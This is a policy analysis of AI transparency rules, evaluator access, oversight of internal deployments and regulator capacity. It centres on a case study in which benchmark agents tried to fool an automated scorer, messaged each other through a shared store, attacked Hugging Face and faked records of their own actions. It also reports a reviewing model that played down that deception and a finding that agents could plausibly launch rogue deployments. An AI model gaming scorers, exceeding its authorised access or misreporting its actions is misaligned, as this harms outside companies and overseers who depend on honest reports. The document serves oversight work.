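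| AB 2013 item | OpenAI's EU summary | Anthropic's EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Common Crawl, its own crawler, unnamed partners | Common Crawl, its own crawler, unnamed licensors |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | In general terms | Barely |
| Number of data points | Broad ranges | Broad ranges |
| Types of data | In general terms | In general terms |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Not stated directly | Not stated directly |
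| Whether bought or licensed | "Other" | Yes, some |
| Whether it includes personal information | Filters "reduce" it | Not stated directly |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cleaning and processing | Filtering and removal of duplicates | Removal of illegal content |
| Period of collection | Given for crawled pages | Given for crawled pages |
| Date of first use in development | Not stated | Not stated |
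| Use of synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

The EU summaries answer most of the twelve questions, though often vaguely. California's law also requires developers to state directly whether their datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and when they first used each dataset. The answer about copyright is the same for almost any model trained on the web. The answer about personal information is more useful to a privacy regulator, but a yes does not show whose information it is or whether the model can repeat it.

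The EU form requires several details that AB 2013 does not, including the names of crawlers, the main domains, the models used to generate synthetic data, and how developers treat websites that opt out. For models released between January 2022 and August 2025, however, AB 2013 has required a summary since January 2026, while the EU gives developers until August 2027.

AB 2013 is also much harder to enforce than the EU's rules. It names no agency to enforce it, a general consumer law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, and developers have no required form to fill in. According to Mondaq, no official guidance explains how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. A developer can therefore comply with a few general paragraphs, and an official who thought them inadequate would have to persuade a court without a published standard to cite.

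xAI, which is suing to overturn AB 2013, has nevertheless published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and one of its voice models. The lab gave both a C for usefulness, slightly better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This doesn't refute xAI's claim that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets, because the summaries may be too general to reveal any. It does weaken the claim that the company cannot describe its data to the public at all.

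### State laws on safety

California's other disclosure law, SB 53, also took effect in January 2026 and concerns dangerous abilities rather than data. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they remove. A developer that makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

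Most of the disclosure SB 53 requires was already common practice. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index published capability evaluations before the law took effect. The law makes it harder for a company to stop publishing, and makes it an offence to break the commitments in its framework. It does not require those commitments to be strong, so a developer can still comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

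The new information goes to the state in private. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. The largest developers must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be the most valuable part of the law, because outsiders cannot test a model that a company has never released. The office is due to publish its first annual, anonymised report on incidents in 2027, so the public has little basis so far for judging what the office has received.

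SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose where their training data came from. On internals, it requires them to disclose only how they protect their models' weights, and it doesn't give the state the power to examine a model, as Article 92 of the EU AI Act does for regulators. If a developer reports that its model failed a test on biological weapons, California officials can read the report but can't require the developer to let them repeat the test.

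New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53 but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither of California's laws provides for such an office, whose staff could compare reports from different companies and notice omissions. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so it has not yet produced any reports. Illinois has also passed a law that requires developers to disclose safety information. These laws mainly extend California's approach to other states, without adding a duty to describe training data.

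Members of Congress have proposed three measures that would go further: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a federal regulator and set up evaluations of frontier models, so developers would presumably have to give officials access to the models as well as documents about them. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give them the same incentive as drug companies to produce evidence.

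## Which disclosures a regulator needs, and who should see them

Officials need different information depending on whether they set rules, approve releases, investigate incidents or enforce privacy or copyright law, and little of it has to be public. The public mostly needs results, such as what tests found, what went wrong and what a company withheld. A regulator, or an auditor it has vetted, can examine the model, its training records and its logs, usually on the developer's own computers. The table gives the narrowest audience that seems sufficient for each task.

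| Task | Information | Narrowest sufficient audience |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a rule | Test results, safety practices and incidents, in a form that allows comparison between companies | The public |
| Approving a release | The model with its safeguards off, permission to train it further, the developer's own test results, and what hazardous text it filtered out | A regulator or vetted auditor |
| Supervising models in use only inside a company | What they can do, what work they do, and who checks it | A regulator |
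| Investigating an incident | Logs, the model's instructions, a working copy of the model, and its training records | A regulator or vetted auditor, who then publishes the findings |
| Enforcing privacy law | Searches of the training data, and records of how the developer collected it | The privacy regulator |
| Enforcing copyright law | Whether a given work is in the data, and how the developer obtained it | The rights holder for the first, a court or regulator for the second |

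Disclosures used to make rules need to be public because a legislature cannot openly debate evidence that only officials have seen. Their readers will mostly be journalists, researchers and legislators' staff rather than people who use chatbots. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Only 28 per cent of the users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of the builders and 49 per cent of the policymakers. The researchers recruited the policymakers largely through their own contacts, so the figure for that group is rough. All three groups mainly wanted transparency to ensure accuracy and privacy. A user who wants to know whether to believe an answer will probably learn more from a list of its sources than from a summary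 of training data.

### Three levels of access for testers

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities, with each level including everything in the one before.

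| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries to versions without safety training or filters, and the model's written reasoning | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and word probabilities | Activations, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets |
| Training data | Which topics the developer left out, and which hazardous ones it kept | Nothing | A detailed breakdown, and how the developer selected and filtered the data |
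| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | A detailed account of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, where the decision to release depends on the tests |

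Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 clearly feasible for frontier companies, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably address any that remain. Companies have already offered outsiders fine-tuning and word probabilities on some models. When they wrote, no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model, or more information about training data than Level 1 requires.

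Level 2 is a sensible default for approving a new frontier model, since fine-tuning has so far exposed hidden abilities better than reading activations has. Elsewhere in their paper, the researchers suggest that developers could estimate how much hazardous text got past their filters. Level 2 should also include that estimate, which would help an evaluator interpret a failed biology test without revealing any of the developer's sources. Under the proposal as written, an evaluator might not get it even at Level 2.

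Time matters as much as access. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed, and they may not be able to use extra information about the model. But if they get twenty working days, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a version that nobody outside the company has tested.

Companies worry that evaluators will leak secrets or carry what they learn to a rival. Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions from other industries would mostly prevent this. Evaluators can work through the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave the company. The developer can also log every file they open and set their accounts to expire. Evaluators, in turn, need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*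 (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Models that never leave the company

Pre-release tests do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model may write training code or produce the data for its successor, so a fault in it could spread. SB 53 requires developers to send California summaries of these risks every quarter, but it doesn't specify what facts the summaries must contain.

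Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, tried to fill that gap. They cover any model that does "privileged" work inside a company, including AI research, the production of training data and the maintenance of core systems, even if customers can also use it. Their questions concern the model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and the company's rules for staff. For example, a developer would disclose whether its models typically run without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Knowing that companies may resist the full list, the researchers picked out four questions to put first:

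- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of the company's public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

These are good priorities, because a regulator can act on the answers without learning how the company trains its models. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They would publish an outline and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Confidentiality has a safety purpose as well as a commercial one, because if a company announced that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might do the same to keep up.

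The proposal's weakness is that nobody can check a report about a model they cannot access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. This underestimates the incentive, since the record will embarrass developers only if someone else finds out the truth.

Outsiders have already made such checks. The non-profit evaluator METR examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies let it use their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system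 for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic could not have listed in a questionnaire because it didn't know about them.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator based permanently at the company could routinely check such reports. The SAFE AI draft would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) contrasts this with the two rival bills, which rely on independent verification organisations. Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican backer, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

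Companies have begun to embed evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries.

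The main worry is that evaluators may not be independent. Someone who works beside a company's engineers every day may come to see problems as the engineers do, and an outside firm depends on the company for access and often for income. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum of options, from a few embedded evaluators with extensive access to many outside auditors with less access but more independence.

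Anthropic has drafted a bill that deals with part of the problem. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would let companies pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, provided that the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. This duty is valuable because the finding would reach someone the company does not control. The payment rule still leaves evaluators with a reason to please the company, since they want to be hired again next year. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning evaluators itself and billing the companies.

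Government evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies they evaluate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster to set up and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. That seems right for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators may also need classified knowledge. But officials can also have reasons to please a company, such as hoping to work there, so outside researchers should still be able to test released models and publish what they find.

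### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these arrangements matter. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

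METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of the outside investigation and gives an unusually frank account of its terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, did the work. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for its models.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit it gave them a much fuller set of 1,196. The three visits totaled six days. The investigators say the extra data greatly improved their report, so a rule that allowed only the original two days would have led to a worse one.

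They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they hide their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. A regulator deciding what OpenAI must change would have needed answers to all four.

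OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. But the company has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report covers events before and after the attack. The investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

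They also could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse.

OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public, except the scope and terms of the investigation. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. The investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had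 influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that those are wrong. Still, an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider whether candour might make companies less willing to invite it again.

No such right existed. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not even trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents attacked a real company, but they did so during an evaluation.

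### What each proposal would have changed

The January proposal on access for testers concerns tests before release, so as written it would have changed nothing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. If a law had applied the same levels to incidents, Level 1 would have given the investigators the right to query the model and more than three times as many days as they had. Level 3 would have added details of the model's training data, which they could have used to begin studying how the behaviour arose.

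But no level includes the records that helped the investigators most, which were the agents' messages and transcripts of what the agents did during the incident. The only transcripts the levels cover are those of the company's own evaluations. In about 7 per cent of the incident transcripts, for instance, the investigators found that agents had faked some records of their own actions. A law on incidents therefore needs its own list of disclosures, including a duty to preserve logs and a copy of the model that investigators can run in isolation.

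The April proposal on internal models might not have covered the prototype. It applies to models that do privileged work, and OpenAI redacted some of the information on how it had used this one. If the proposal did apply, a regulator would have known before July whether OpenAI was watching for unauthorised communication between agents, which could have prompted a useful question. The timetable would have helped less, because after a report on 1 May, the next would have been due on 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended. The duty to report significant changes sooner works only if the company notices them, and Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

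Embedded government evaluators would probably have made the most difference. OpenAI and the outside investigators reached their agreement on 29 July, 16 days after the last meaningful attack. Evaluators already on site could have started at once and might have asked to test the model before OpenAI locked it away. It is much less certain that they would have prevented the attack. To do that, they would have had to inspect how OpenAI isolated its agents as well as how the agents scored, because the danger came from the test itself. OpenAI's own staff missed the problem among tens of thousands of agents. The SAFE AI draft would not help soon, because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

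None of the three proposals settles who chooses an investigation's questions, which was the most serious limit on this investigation. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further and asked for the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The board decides what to examine and publishes its own conclusions, with technical help from the manufacturer. That is a better model than investigating at a company's invitation, at least for incidents that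 harm people outside the company.

### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, and that the companies feared embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and forbidding evaluators to work at two companies at once.

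Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval of whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

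Anthropic's distinction is hard to defend. A new firm has the most to lose from offending its client, so it most needs protection from a veto. OpenAI's position is more reasonable but depends on what counts as confidential. The details that matter most for judging a risk, such as how a company trained the model that misbehaved, may also be its most valuable secrets.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. Independent evaluation is one of the four measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, but the accord does not specify how it should work.

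The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests a compromise. The company could correct errors and point out passages that would endanger security, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, give the reasons for any redactions and disclose whether there was any serious disagreement. A law should require something close to this, but it should also require that the regulator always receive the complete report. After the Hugging Face attack, the fullest account the investigators wrote went to OpenAI, the company under investigation. If a regulator had received it too, the redactions in the public version would have mattered much less.

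### The staff and computers to use it all

A regulator needs people who can use the information it receives. Testing a model before release takes security specialists and biologists who can write realistic tasks, and engineers who can fine-tune a model and read its activations. Searching training data takes people who can find reworded text as well as exact copies. Investigating an incident also takes lawyers who can demand documents and question staff under oath.

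Testing would require a manageable number of staff. Suppose that five developers each release four major models a year, and that a team of six spends 20 working days testing each model in each of three areas: cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The testing would take 7,200 person-days a year, or the full-time work of about 33 people. The EU's AI Office recently gained 38 staff, though they have many other duties.

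Hiring the right 33 people is harder. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, urges California to strengthen its evaluation capacity. Its contributors' later jobs show how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the guide, Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, Ball has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

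Computing power is the other constraint. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens long. Even at 2 million tokens each, a person reading 90,000 words a day would need almost a century of working days to read them all. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and playing down the agents' deception, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. A regulator should be able to use a different company's model, or its own, and run it on computers that the company under investigation does not control.

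A strict law can become a formality if the regulator lacks staff and computers. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the American government's testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace with their releases.
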